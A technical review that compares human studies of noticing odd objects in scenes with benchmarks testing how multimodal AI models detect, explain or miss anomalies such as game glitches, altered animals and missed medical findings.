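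The strangest thing about the picture is that the dog is doing something only people do. Neither relation captures this, because the list has no relation between an agent and an action. A dog asleep on the weight bench breaks the same two rules but is much less odd. In a gym where the owner's dog naps on the bench every afternoon, the dog would break no rule even while pressing the bar. Stretching Position to cover a barbell in a dog's paws would make it cover almost any arrangement, and the list would no longer be informative.

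Biederman and colleagues considered their five rules sufficient, meaning that a scene that breaks none of them will not look anomalous. They invited proposals for a sixth rule and reported that several years of discussion had produced no acceptable one. The most frequent suggestion was an upside-down object, which they rejected as a change to the object's own features. An animal in a human role seems a better candidate.

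*You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* (Shir, Abudarham and Mudrik, 2021) comes closer to this kind of oddity. It presents 120 pairs of pictures in which a person uses either a suitable or an unsuitable object. In one pair, a man takes a photograph with a camera or a porcupine, and in another, a child washes a car with a sponge or an ice cream sandwich. The two objects are similar in size and the person holds them in a similar way, so the oddity comes from what the object is. All the agents are human, however, whereas a matching test for the dog would keep the barbell and change the lifter.

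People may see some relations between objects directly, without reasoning about them. Hafri and Firestone's *The Perception of Relations* reviews evidence that the visual system automatically sorts arrangements of objects into types, much as it computes colour and shape. Their examples include containment (an apple in a bowl) and support (a bowl on a table). People could see that a dog is under a bar in the same way, but to find this odd they also need to know what dogs usually do.

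### Recognising and judging objects at a glance

Biederman and colleagues tested whether an object is harder to perceive when it breaks a normal relation to its scene. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for them to look at a second point. A dot then marked one location, and the student said whether the named object had been there. The students missed 24.9 percent of the objects with normal relations to the scene and 45.0 percent of those that broke one or more of these relations.

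Misses alone can mislead, because a person who rarely says "yes" will miss a lot. The researchers therefore also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means performance at chance. The students' d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for improbable ones, 1.05 for those in the wrong position and 0.61 for those of the wrong size. An odd object did not make the other objects in the scene harder to detect. Biederman and colleagues concluded that the students had understood the scene correctly and that their expectations had hindered, or at least not helped, their perception of the odd object.

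In a second experiment, 48 people learned in advance which object to judge and where it would appear. They only had to decide whether it was normal or broke a rule. They detected 88 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 10.3 percent of the normal objects. If we assume two bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to a d′ of 2.44 and an AUROC of about 0.96.

The two experiments also show why recognition is a poor measure of whether people notice a violation. When an object broke more rules, people generally found it harder to recognise but easier to identify as a violation.

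Miguel Eckstein and colleagues found in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017) that people searching for an object often missed it when it was the wrong size for the scene, but the networks they tested did not. The networks may have done better because they made less use of an object's expected size, which is needed to notice that a size is wrong.

Later experiments used colour photographs. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) includes a study that Davenport had published with Mary Potter the year before. They pasted objects into 28 settings, such as a zebra on the African plains and a sofa in a living room, and then swapped them in pairs, putting the sofa on the plains and the zebra in the living room. Viewers saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, and typed what they had seen. Twelve people took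 part in each experiment.

| Viewers named | In a fitting pair | In an odd pair | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| The setting | 70% | 54% | 68% |

The effect worked in both directions, so a dog on the bench might also make the gym harder to recognise. Across 168 odd pictures, only one response named the object that would have suited the setting.

These viewers knew the object might not fit, but they only had to name what they saw, so the study doesn't measure how often they noticed the mismatch. The loss of accuracy probably also depends on viewing time. It was 14 percentage points in this study, but only one point when people listed everything they could identify in Gairola and colleagues' generated scenes.

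### The dispute over guessing

Some researchers dispute that odd settings impair perception. As Davenport explains, Hollingworth and Henderson attributed the earlier results to guessing. A person who has read "sofa" and glimpses a living room may say "yes" whether or not there was a sofa. Biederman and colleagues found more false alarms for names that suited the scene, but they averaged these with the false alarms for unsuitable names, which made people look more sensitive to fitting objects than they were. Hollingworth and Henderson reproduced the advantage for fitting objects with this calculation, but it disappeared when they kept the two false-alarm rates separate. They also found no advantage when viewers chose between two objects that suited the scene equally well or equally badly.

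Davenport argues that their design favoured the odd objects. When a scene contained one, viewers were always tested on it, whereas in a normal scene they could be tested on any of several fitting objects. Their viewers also saw the same objects and scenes repeatedly, which could have weakened the effect. In Davenport's study with Potter, viewers saw each object and scene only once and were not given names to choose from.

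The naming result has since held up in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, which compared whole scenes with a baseline of scrambled materials. Odd scenes made objects harder to name, but fitting scenes gave no measurable help. On this evidence, odd settings do impair human recognition at brief exposures, although Biederman's figures may overstate the effect.

### What brain recordings can show

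Researchers can time the effect of an odd scene more precisely with electrodes on the scalp than from people's answers. They align the voltage recordings to the moment the picture appears, average them over many trials to get an event-related potential, and compare the averages for ordinary and odd scenes. A well-known example of an event-related potential is the N400, a negative shift about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its sentence.

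Ganis and Kutas found a similar shift for pictures in *An electrophysiological study of scene effects on object identification* (2003). Brain responses to fitting objects, such as a pot in a kitchen, and odd ones, such as a desk in a river, diverged from about 300 milliseconds. People also took longer to respond to the odd objects.

Seeing someone perform an action with the wrong object has much the same effect. Mudrik, Lamy and Deouell (2010), in *ERP evidence for context congruity effects during simultaneous object-scene processing*, compared brain responses to a man playing a violin and a man "playing" a broomstick. The responses began to differ at about 270 milliseconds, and the difference lasted about 330 milliseconds. A second difference, between 650 and 850 milliseconds, may reflect people evaluating the scene further or preparing their answer. Estimates of when the earliest difference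 begins vary, and *An ERP Investigation of Object-Scene Incongruity* puts it at about 170 milliseconds.

The brain also seems to respond differently to different kinds of violation. In *Differential Electrophysiological Signatures of Semantic and Syntactic Scene Processing*, Võ and Wolfe (2013) found that objects that didn't suit the meaning of a scene produced an early negative shift (N300–N400) in the brain's electrical activity. Mildly misplaced objects produced a late positive shift, similar to the response to a grammatical error. A beer bottle hovering in the air produced an early negative shift but no late positive one. The bench-pressing dog is wrong in both meaning and place, so these results don't predict a single response to it.

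Such signals can appear even when viewers aren't asked about oddity. In *Synchronous contextual irregularities affect early scene processing*, a follow-up to the broomstick study, viewers only reported how many hands the person in the picture was using. Their brain responses to fitting and odd scenes diverged from about 210 milliseconds. But counting hands draws attention to the odd object's location, and the researchers considered their manipulation of attention too weak to show whether the response depends on attention.

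A difference in voltage doesn't show that a person consciously noticed anything or would have mentioned it, just as a difference in a network's activations doesn't show that the network will report it. The voltage difference may not even require a recognisable arrangement. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, researchers placed objects on textures instead of real scenes. The response to unsuitable objects was about half as large as with real scenes between 250 and 350 milliseconds, and about 80 percent as large between 350 and 600. Much of the signal may therefore reflect whether an object suits a type of place. A stricter test would compare a man bench-pressing beside his dog with the dog bench-pressing beside the man, since only the arrangement differs.

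### Inattentional blindness

In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film of a basketball game and count the passes. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, and about half the viewers didn't notice. Failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness.

Experts can also miss unusual things when they are looking for something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) inserted a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, notes that 83 percent of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, although many had looked directly at it. Shin also cites a case in which the missed detail mattered. Eleven of twelve ophthalmologists who were asked whether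 to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity.

Viewers in Biederman's second experiment detected 88 percent of the violations in 150 milliseconds because they knew what to judge and where to look. The basketball viewers had much longer to see the gorilla, but their task gave them a reason to ignore it.

Oddity might still attract attention on its own, but the evidence is mixed. Davenport describes an eye-tracking study from 1978 in which viewers looked earlier at implausible objects, such as an octopus in a farm scene. A 1999 study found that viewers looked at such objects longer and more often, but not earlier. A plausible explanation from Biederman and colleagues is that an odd object is harder to perceive, but once people perceive it, it is likely to be the most interesting thing in the picture. A casual viewer would almost certainly notice the bench-pressing dog, which is large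 and central, but someone counting the weight plates in the same photograph might miss it.

### Multimodal models with a narrow task

Shin tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models. Shin added either a yellow star or a faint disc at different positions in 12 images, mostly chest X-rays, to make 48 pictures. Shin gave the models two prompts, one to count the pairs of ribs and one to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. The four models reported the star in 79 to 96 percent of cases when asked to describe everything, but two of them never mentioned it when asked to count ribs.

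Shin also gave the models written descriptions of scans that showed both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as air trapped around a lung. The models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but often omitted it when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

| Model | Reported the star while counting ribs | Reported the danger while assessing the nodule |
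|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 48% |

More capable models did not always report the dangerous finding more often. On a smaller set of 24 written cases, GPT-5 never reported it under a narrow prompt, though only nine cases with the nodule work-up gave usable pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when the prompt forbade mentioning other findings. Shin suggests that developers may weigh following instructions and reporting dangers differently during training.

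One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin rightly replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, but the two failures may still be quite different. Viewers who miss the gorilla don't know it was there, whereas a model might process the star and leave it out because nobody asked for it. The open prompt shows only that the model can report the star when it processes the image again under a different instruction. Shin accepts that the mechanisms probably differ and claims only that the behaviour is similar.

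Shin compares the models' omission rates for the star, 46 to 100 percent, with people's rates in the two gorilla studies, roughly 50 and 83 percent. These figures can't be used to rank people against models because the stimuli, tasks and scoring all differed.

Other recent studies compare people and models on the same material, but they don't test inattention. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measured which object matters most to a description of a scene. People agreed with each other on the top object in 73 percent of scenes, while 19 vision-language models agreed with people in 57 to 65 percent. A model that gives less weight to the dog than a person would might leave its behaviour out of a caption, but the study didn't measure whether anyone found a scene odd. People can do far better than models when the task is explicitly to find something wrong. In *Multimodal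 Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people scored about 79 to 87 percent, and no model exceeded 38.2 percent.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between people and a model should match viewing time as far as possible. A person who sees a picture for 80 milliseconds gets one glimpse, with sharp vision only near the point of gaze. In Biederman's first experiment, people missed more objects when the objects were small or far from that point. A model receives the whole image and may reason about it at length. No processing time for a model is strictly equivalent to 80 milliseconds of human vision, but researchers could test people with both brief and unhurried viewing, and test the model with both immediate answers and extended reasoning.

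People and models must also receive matching instructions. Asking a model whether the dog on the bench is normal would match Biederman's second experiment, but answering that question is much easier than deciding unprompted to mention the dog. In a test like the gorilla film, people and the model should do the same counting task and then answer the same follow-up question. The model should answer without seeing the image again, because people have to rely on memory.

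The share of odd pictures in an experiment, called the base rate, affects what people expect. In Biederman's first experiment, 205 of the 247 slides contained a violation, so the students had good reason to expect one. Viewers of the gorilla film had no reason to expect a gorilla. After seeing one, a person will look out for another, so each person can provide only one unsuspecting trial, whereas a model can start afresh with every picture. To give people and models the same history, researchers could either recruit many people and show each of them a single odd picture, or keep the earlier pictures in the model's input.

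When odd scenes are rare, a smaller share of the alarms people raise are correct, just as with detectors. If one scene in a thousand were odd and people had the hit and false-alarm rates from Biederman's second experiment, only one in 118 of their alarms would be correct. In everyday life, people presumably demand more evidence before calling a scene odd, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more odd scenes.

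## Tests that ask models what is strange in a picture

Some models answer in sentences, so researchers can ask them directly about oddities instead of inferring from a score or a missed object whether they noticed one. The three main approaches are to ask whether a picture is odd, yes or no, to ask what is odd about it, and to ask for a description without mentioning oddity. Only the third allows a model to report an oddity unprompted.

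### One set of pictures, three questions

*GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared three questions on the same pictures. The 593 test pictures show glitches, which are things a video game displays by mistake, such as a person floating in the air or two people driving an invisible car. Most came from clips that players had posted on Reddit. The researchers also collected 330 frames of ordinary play. A language model, Llama 2, compared each answer with a short human description of the glitch to check whether the answer mentioned it.

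| Question | GPT-4V, glitches found | GPT-4V, ordinary frames passed | LLaVA-1.5-13B, glitches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unusual about this image? | 57.2% | 88.2% | 36.3% |
| What is wrong with this image? | 29.5% | 95.5% | 34.7% |
| Describe the image in detail | 64.9% | not reported | 30.5% |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image model at the time, found almost twice as many glitches when asked what was "unusual" in a frame instead of what was "wrong". Asked what was wrong with a frame in which rain fell inside a room, it replied that nothing was inherently wrong and discussed the colour of Batman's suit. But with "unusual" it also raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of ordinary frames, compared with 4.5 percent with "wrong". The hit and false-alarm rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 for "unusual" and 1.2 for "wrong", so the wording mostly changed how readily GPT-4V reported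 a problem. The comparison is rough because a hit required the right glitch, while any complaint about an ordinary frame counted as a false alarm.

GPT-4V did best when it just described the picture. In some cases it must have mentioned the glitch in a description but failed to pick it out when asked what was unusual. But a long description is more likely to include the right detail, and the judge gave credit for mentioning the glitch whether or not the model called it strange. For example, a description that included "a dog on its back holds up a barbell" would count as a success.

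### Failing to see and failing to know

A model may fail to explain an odd picture because it misreads the picture or because it doesn't know what is normal. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) presents WHOOPS!, a benchmark that can partly separate these two causes.

Thirty designers made the test's 500 pictures with image generators such as Midjourney. Each designer first wrote a prompt that combined two things likely to occur together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, then replaced one of them to make the combination implausible, for instance swapping the notebook for a smartphone. A picture took around 25 attempts. The designers checked that three other people understood what was odd about each picture and that it contained no other oddities.

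The researchers sorted the pictures into 26 kinds of oddity, including "atypical activity", which would fit the dog. They then set models four tasks. The main one was to explain in a sentence what made a picture strange. The others were to write a caption, to choose a detailed caption over a vague one, and to answer questions about the picture's content. The designers also made a normal version of 100 of the odd pictures, and models had to label each picture as weird or normal.

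| System (2023) | Weird or normal? | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, without extra training | 50% | 0% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on other WHOOPS! pictures | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-3, given BLIP2's caption | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-3, given a person's caption | 74% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 95% |

GPT-3 is a language model that cannot process images, so it relied on captions. People accepted 33 percent of its explanations when the captions came from the vision-language model BLIP2, and 68 percent when people wrote the captions. The simplest reading is that 35 points of the 62-point shortfall came from errors in recognizing what the picture showed, and the other 27 from gaps in knowledge.

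That reading understates how much the human captions help. The people who wrote them were instructed to include both of the elements that made the picture odd. Someone who writes "a dog bench-presses a barbell" has already decided what matters in the picture, so a model given this sentence doesn't have to pick those details out from the mirrors, mats and water bottles. The 35 points therefore reflect selecting the relevant details as well as seeing them.

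Missing knowledge may not explain all of the 27 points either. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues later gave the human captions to GPT-4 and two small versions of Llama 2, and had GPT-4 grade the explanations. All the models scored between 69 and 71 percent, even one with 7 billion parameters. If knowledge were the main limit, GPT-4 should have scored well above the others. Perhaps the captions lacked some necessary detail, or the grading was too strict.

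BLIP2 also captioned pictures without being asked whether they were odd. Annotators accepted 89 percent of its captions for ordinary pictures but 49 percent for odd ones. For example, it captioned a picture of ice skates on a wooden basketball floor as a person skating on an ice rink, which left out what was strange about the picture.

### Real photographs

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tests models on photographs and screenshots of things that really happened, collected from four Reddit forums on topics such as minor annoyances and unsafe workplaces. The oddity in a generated picture is usually the main subject, but the median anomaly in CAVE takes up only 16 percent of the image, often among clutter. Real pictures also include kinds of oddity, such as a missing button in a lift, that a designer who swaps one object for another is unlikely to produce.

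Five online workers judged whether each picture was anomalous and described any anomaly and what they would have expected instead. Expert annotators then merged these answers, discarded those that relied on guesswork, and drew a box around each anomaly. The final set has 309 anomalous pictures, containing 334 anomalies, and 52 normal ones.

The annotators also gave each anomaly a category. The table shows how well models described the anomalies in each category, as an F1 score averaged over eight models and several prompting methods.

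| Category | What is wrong | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Textual anomaly | Some text is illogical or unexpected | 56 |
| Entity presence | Something is there that shouldn't be | 53 |
| Entity attribute | An object has the wrong colour, shape, orientation or use | 37 |
| Spatial relation | Something is in the wrong place relative to something else | 33 |
| Uniformity breach | One element breaks a regular pattern | 29 |
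| Entity absence | An expected object is missing | 28 |

The bench-pressing dog would probably count as an entity that shouldn't be there. No category is specifically for an agent doing something its kind never does, and the same is true of the five relations that Biederman and colleagues proposed for scenes.

Three other people rated how severe, surprising and hard to spot each anomaly was. They agreed fairly well about severity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less about surprise (0.32). People who agree that a picture is odd may still disagree about how odd it is.

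Bhagwatkar and colleagues divided understanding an anomaly into three tasks: *describing* what is anomalous, *explaining* why it is anomalous, and *justifying* it with a plausible account of how it came about. For describing, they told the model to return an empty answer if nothing was wrong, so the task covered both whether something was odd and what it was. For explaining, they gave the model the human description of the anomaly.

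| Model | Describing (F1) | Explaining (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 51.2 | 88.0% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 46.0 | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 43.3 | 80.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, best open model | 36.7 | 83.8% |

GPT-4o found half of the anomalies, and 52.4 percent of the anomalies it reported were real. In one photograph, a man stands at the far end of a plank with no other support or safety gear. GPT-4o, o1 and three open models all returned an empty answer for this photograph.

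Models could usually explain why an anomaly was unusual once it had been identified, even if they had missed it themselves. GPT-4o correctly explained 90.9 percent of the anomalies it had found and 85.2 percent of those it had missed. This suggests a failure to see or select the anomaly, as with WHOOPS!, rather than a lack of knowledge, but the explanation task is an easy test of knowledge. A model given the description "the label on the water bottle is upside down" only has to add that labels are normally the right way up.

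Justifying the anomalies was harder for GPT-4o. Three annotators compared its justifications with human ones for 50 anomalies it had found and 50 it had missed. In each group, they preferred GPT-4o's justification in fewer than seven cases on average for plausibility, for relevance and for creativity. One picture shows a birthday cake with candles that give the age as 292. The human annotator took this for a joke, while GPT-4o suggested that someone had meant 29 or 92 and had put the candles in the wrong order.

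The researchers classified 86 of the false alarms by hand and attributed 44 percent to misperception, 49 percent to faulty reasoning and the rest to both. In one case of faulty reasoning, several models flagged a star beside the "1" on a lift panel, though this is a common way to mark the ground floor. Asking a model three times and keeping only the anomalies it reported at least twice reduced the average number of false alarms from 191 to 142 and increased the number of real anomalies found. GPT-4o's best F1 score with any prompt was 56.6.

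These models are about two years old, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-4o also did better on anomalies that people found surprising and easy to spot. A large dog under a barbell is both, so the average CAVE score probably underestimates how often even GPT-4o would point it out when asked.

### Odd pictures with ordinary explanations

A gym might have staged the picture of the dog for an advertisement, and a system that could suggest this explanation would be more useful than one that only flagged the picture as unusual. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with 1,015 real images, each paired with a sentence describing an outcome. In 515 pairs, the picture looks odd but the outcome is ordinary. For example, a picture of blackened bananas is paired with a sentence about a person who enjoyed banana bread without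 any health concerns. In the other 500, the picture is ordinary but the outcome is surprising. In one of these, the picture shows a backpack on a bench and the outcome is an arrest by the police. The model must write an explanation that connects the picture to the outcome. For the backpack, a human annotator suggested that somebody had hidden drugs in it while the owner was in the restroom.

The researchers tested seven open models, sometimes giving them one, three or five worked examples first. They compared random examples with examples retrieved for their similarity to the new case. Their retrieval method measures picture similarity and text similarity separately, then combines them, because the benchmark deliberately pairs pictures with texts that don't match. GPT-4o judged whether each model's explanation was better than a reference explanation that a person had written and GPT-4o had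 improved.

Son and colleagues report that retrieval improved the win rate by an average of 8.3 percent in relative terms. The average absolute gain in their results was about 2 percentage points. Retrieved examples beat random ones in 25 of 42 comparisons, tied in two and lost in 15. A small human evaluation of one model, Phi-4-multimodal, showed a larger benefit. With five retrieved examples, people preferred its explanations to the reference in 32 percent of odd-picture cases, compared with 12 percent with random examples. For ordinary pictures, the figures were 56 and 44 percent. Each percentage is based on only 50 cases.

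WHOOPS! tests whether a model can say what is strange in a picture, which an alarm does not do. It doesn't measure noticing, because the model never has to decide whether a picture is odd. A model could also score well by calling every unusual combination wrong, but its answers wouldn't be useful when a combination had an innocent cause.

### Answers from memory

A model's knowledge of what is normal can make it misreport a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked models counting questions about them. They used image generators to give 91 animals an extra leg, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, and removed or replaced chess pieces. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal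 have?"

The five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent, and 75.7 percent of their answers would have been right for the unaltered version. For animal legs, accuracy was 2.12 percent. The 17.05 percent average overstates how well they did, because one of the seven tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing gives 50 percent. The other six tasks averaged about 11 percent.

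Asking directly about the altered feature helped only a little. When Vo and colleagues asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about pictures where the answer was no, the models were right 25.11 percent of the time. Telling the models to check their answers, telling them to rely only on the image, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas all made little difference. Some reasoning models' responses questioned whether the examples were valid, so these models could evidently flag a five-legged puma when the prompt described one, even though they missed one in the picture.

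The vision encoders, the parts of these models that process the image, probably captured the number of legs. A simple classifier trained on encoder output judged that number with 95.26 percent accuracy. The five tested models are closed, so the classifier must have used encoders from other models, and it can't show where the closed ones go wrong. It still complicates the WHOOPS! result, because a model that seems to miss something in an image may be failing to use information its encoder has already captured.

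The background also contributed to the errors. Removing it raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and more than halved the share of answers that matched the familiar version. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 percent at most, and reasoning beyond that point lowered it. People working under a time limit scored between roughly 45 and 96 percent.

Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a later benchmark, suggests that the problem persisted, though in a milder form on its questions. It compares accuracy on original and altered pictures. GPT-5 fell from 78.3 to 46.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7 to 46.6 percent, and the errors shifted towards what prior knowledge would suggest. Showing the original next to the altered picture helped many models, but only partly. The researchers couldn't finish evaluating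 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview within their usage quota, and stronger models are now available.

Vo and colleagues asked for only a number in curly brackets, so, as in the object-naming experiments, the models could not remark on anything strange. But a model that answered "4" for a five-legged animal had missed the extra leg, the only thing that made the picture odd, so it could hardly have mentioned it in a caption.

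### False alarms on ordinary pictures

CAVE's 52 normal pictures could provide a false-alarm rate, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues combine false alarms on them with wrong reports about the anomalous pictures.

The clearest recent figures again come from video games. For *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) modified an open-source game so they could switch five kinds of glitch on and off, including floating characters, missing body parts and corrupted surfaces. They showed models 500 frames with a glitch and 500 without, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each frame had one. In one condition the model saw only the test frame, and in another it also saw a normal frame of a similar scene from the same video. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

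| Model | Frames shown | Glitches found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Test frame only | 34% | about 5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | With a normal frame | 64% | about 10% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Test frame only | 61% | about 26% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | With a normal frame | 98% | about 71% | 1.5 |

When given only the test frame, Gemini found many more glitches than GPT-5 but raised about five times as many false alarms. Overall, it was worse at telling frames with glitches from normal ones, so ranking the models only by glitches found would have put them in the wrong order.

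The normal frame made both models more sensitive to glitches. In one example, a robot was missing its right arm, and GPT-5 judged the frame free of glitches until it saw the same robot with two arms. An unrelated frame had almost no effect on either model, so the benefit came from having a relevant comparison. But the normal frame also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 67 to 63 percent, because Gemini began to treat most differences between the two frames as glitches.

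In practice, a person or a program has to choose the normal frame. Yu and colleagues tried using the most recent frame that the model had labeled clean. GPT-5 then found 48 percent of the glitches, compared with 34 percent without a reference frame and 64 percent with one picked by a person. A gym's camera could supply earlier frames in the same way, but a single photograph from the web has no earlier frames to compare it with.

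Other models flag too few unusual events. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) reports that multimodal models tend to default to "normal" and rarely flag abnormal events when they judge real surveillance clips without special guidance. This fits GPT-5's results on isolated game frames, though not Gemini's. A high threshold for flagging events may be sensible for a camera that records mostly uneventful footage, provided its operator knows how much it misses.

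### Reports that nobody asked for

A strict test of whether a model reports strangeness unprompted would ask it about something else and count how often it still said the picture was strange. The "describe" question in GlitchBench comes close, but a description can be marked correct without calling the picture strange. The same is true of captions in WHOOPS!, since a perfect caption may only state the facts.

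In Shin's X-ray experiment, the request to describe everything included an explicit invitation to mention anything unexpected or artificial, so the resulting reports were prompted too.

Shin also checked for false alarms on 11 images with nothing added. No model reported a nonexistent object while counting ribs. When invited to mention anything unexpected, GPT-4o reported a nonexistent artificial object in 4 of the 11 images, and the two Claude models did so in at most 2. Asking a model to look for something odd can therefore lead it to report things that aren't there, much as the word "unusual" did with GPT-4V.

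Models may fail to mention something unusual partly because their answers are short. In another experiment with written descriptions of scans, Shin varied the number of questions about a lung nodule in the prompt. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned a second, life-threatening finding, while with no specific question they averaged 1,770 characters and always mentioned it. As the number of questions rose from one to three and its answers grew longer, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from mentioning the finding in 0 percent of answers to 88 percent, but the two OpenAI models still never mentioned it. A one-sentence caption of the dog in the gym may likewise leave little room for comment, though length alone evidently doesn't explain every omission.

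In a small trial, Shin gave each narrow report and the original description to a second model and told it to look for critical omissions. It found the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had nothing to find. This check makes the overall system more reliable, but the second model is again answering a prompt about what is wrong.

The missing experiment is easy to set up. Researchers could give a model the picture of the dog lifting the bar and a matching picture of a man lifting it, and ask only for a caption. They would count how often the captions described each picture as strange, funny or staged, separately from how often they simply named the dog. If the captions described only the dog picture as unusual, the model would be responding as a casual human viewer does.

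### Clues left by image generators

Many of these tests use generated or edited pictures, so a model could detect traces of the generation or editing instead of the oddity. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined a collection in which an editing program had inserted objects into ordinary photographs. GPT-4o found 91 percent of the anomalies in a sample of 500. But the edits often left visible flaws, such as half an elephant, which a model can flag without recognizing that the object is out of place.

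On WHOOPS!, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 85.3 with the same prompt that gave 51.2 on CAVE. WHOOPS! pictures are also simpler and their oddities more prominent, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of generator flaws alone. The flaws actually lowered the WHOOPS! score, because GPT-4o sometimes correctly pointed out nonsensical writing or a missing part that the designer hadn't intended, and the scoring counted this as a false alarm.

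The weird-or-normal task in WHOOPS! has a better control. A generator made both pictures in each pair, so a model can't tell them apart just by recognising generated images. Some bias could remain, because generators may draw unfamiliar combinations less well than familiar ones. For instance, a generator will probably draw a dog's paws gripping a barbell less well than a man's hands.

Bitton-Guetta and colleagues also compared BLIP2's captions for triplets of an odd generated picture, an ordinary generated picture and a similar real photograph. In 40 percent of the triplets, only the caption for the odd picture was wrong. BLIP2 described ordinary generated pictures as accurately as real photographs, so generated images were not harder for it in general.

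Image generators can also fail to produce the oddity a test needs. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. They therefore inspected every picture by hand and rejected those in which the alteration was unclear. They avoided this problem with their flags, boards and grids by drawing them with ordinary computer code. The modified game avoids it for glitches, because one graphics engine renders both the normal and the faulty frames.

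### Test pictures in the training data

A model trained on an explanation of why a picture is strange can repeat it without working it out. This is a considerable risk for these benchmarks. The WHOOPS! pictures and their explanations have been public since 2023, before the version of GPT-4o that scored 85.3. The CAVE pictures came from the most popular posts in their forums, so they were online before the benchmark existed, probably with comments pointing out the problem. Each glitch in GlitchBench is linked to a discussion of it among players.

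A high score is harder to interpret when the pictures are public, especially for the newest models, because the answers had been public longer when those models were trained. Public availability doesn't prove that a model trained on a picture or memorized it, and GPT-4o's modest score on CAVE suggests that any memorization of those posts didn't help much.

The optical illusions in Vo and colleagues' benchmark help show whether a model is perceiving a picture or remembering the answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. All five models could name the standard illusions and give the textbook answers. The researchers changed the drawings so that the correct answer was reversed, for example by making the two circles different sizes. Accuracy on the altered drawings was 23.74 percent, while the overall average of 50.87 percent implies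 about 78 percent on the originals. If the test had used only the originals, remembered answers would have been mistaken for accurate perception.

The 100 ordinary counterparts in WHOOPS! could serve the same purpose. A model that has memorized the picture of Einstein with a smartphone might also call the version with a notebook strange, or even report a phone that isn't there. A similar check for the dog photograph would put the man back on the bench, keep everything else the same, and test whether the model still explains the joke.

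## Systems built to flag unusual scenes

Several research groups have built systems that detect scenes with odd combinations of ordinary objects. Each adds something to plain recognition, such as statistics on which objects appear together or a language model's general knowledge. When the builders remove one of these additions and repeat the test, the change in score indicates how much that addition mattered.

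### Models of which objects belong together

In *Context models and out-of-context objects* (2012), Myung Jin Choi, Antonio Torralba and Alan Willsky linked object categories in a tree. Finding one category changes the probability of the others, so a road might make a car more likely and a sofa less likely. An object that is very unlikely given the rest of the picture may be out of context.

Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, describe early work of this kind as relying on hand-crafted relations. They replaced these with a neural network that learns from ordinary photographs which objects go together. It works in four steps:

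1. An object detector draws a box around each object.
2. A classifier labels each object using only the contents of its box.
3. A graph network, which passes information between the boxes, labels each object again. One part, the representation graph, shares visual features between objects. Another, the context graph, predicts a label from the labels, positions and sizes of the other objects.
4. The system compares the two sets of label probabilities and flags the object if they differ too much.

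The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

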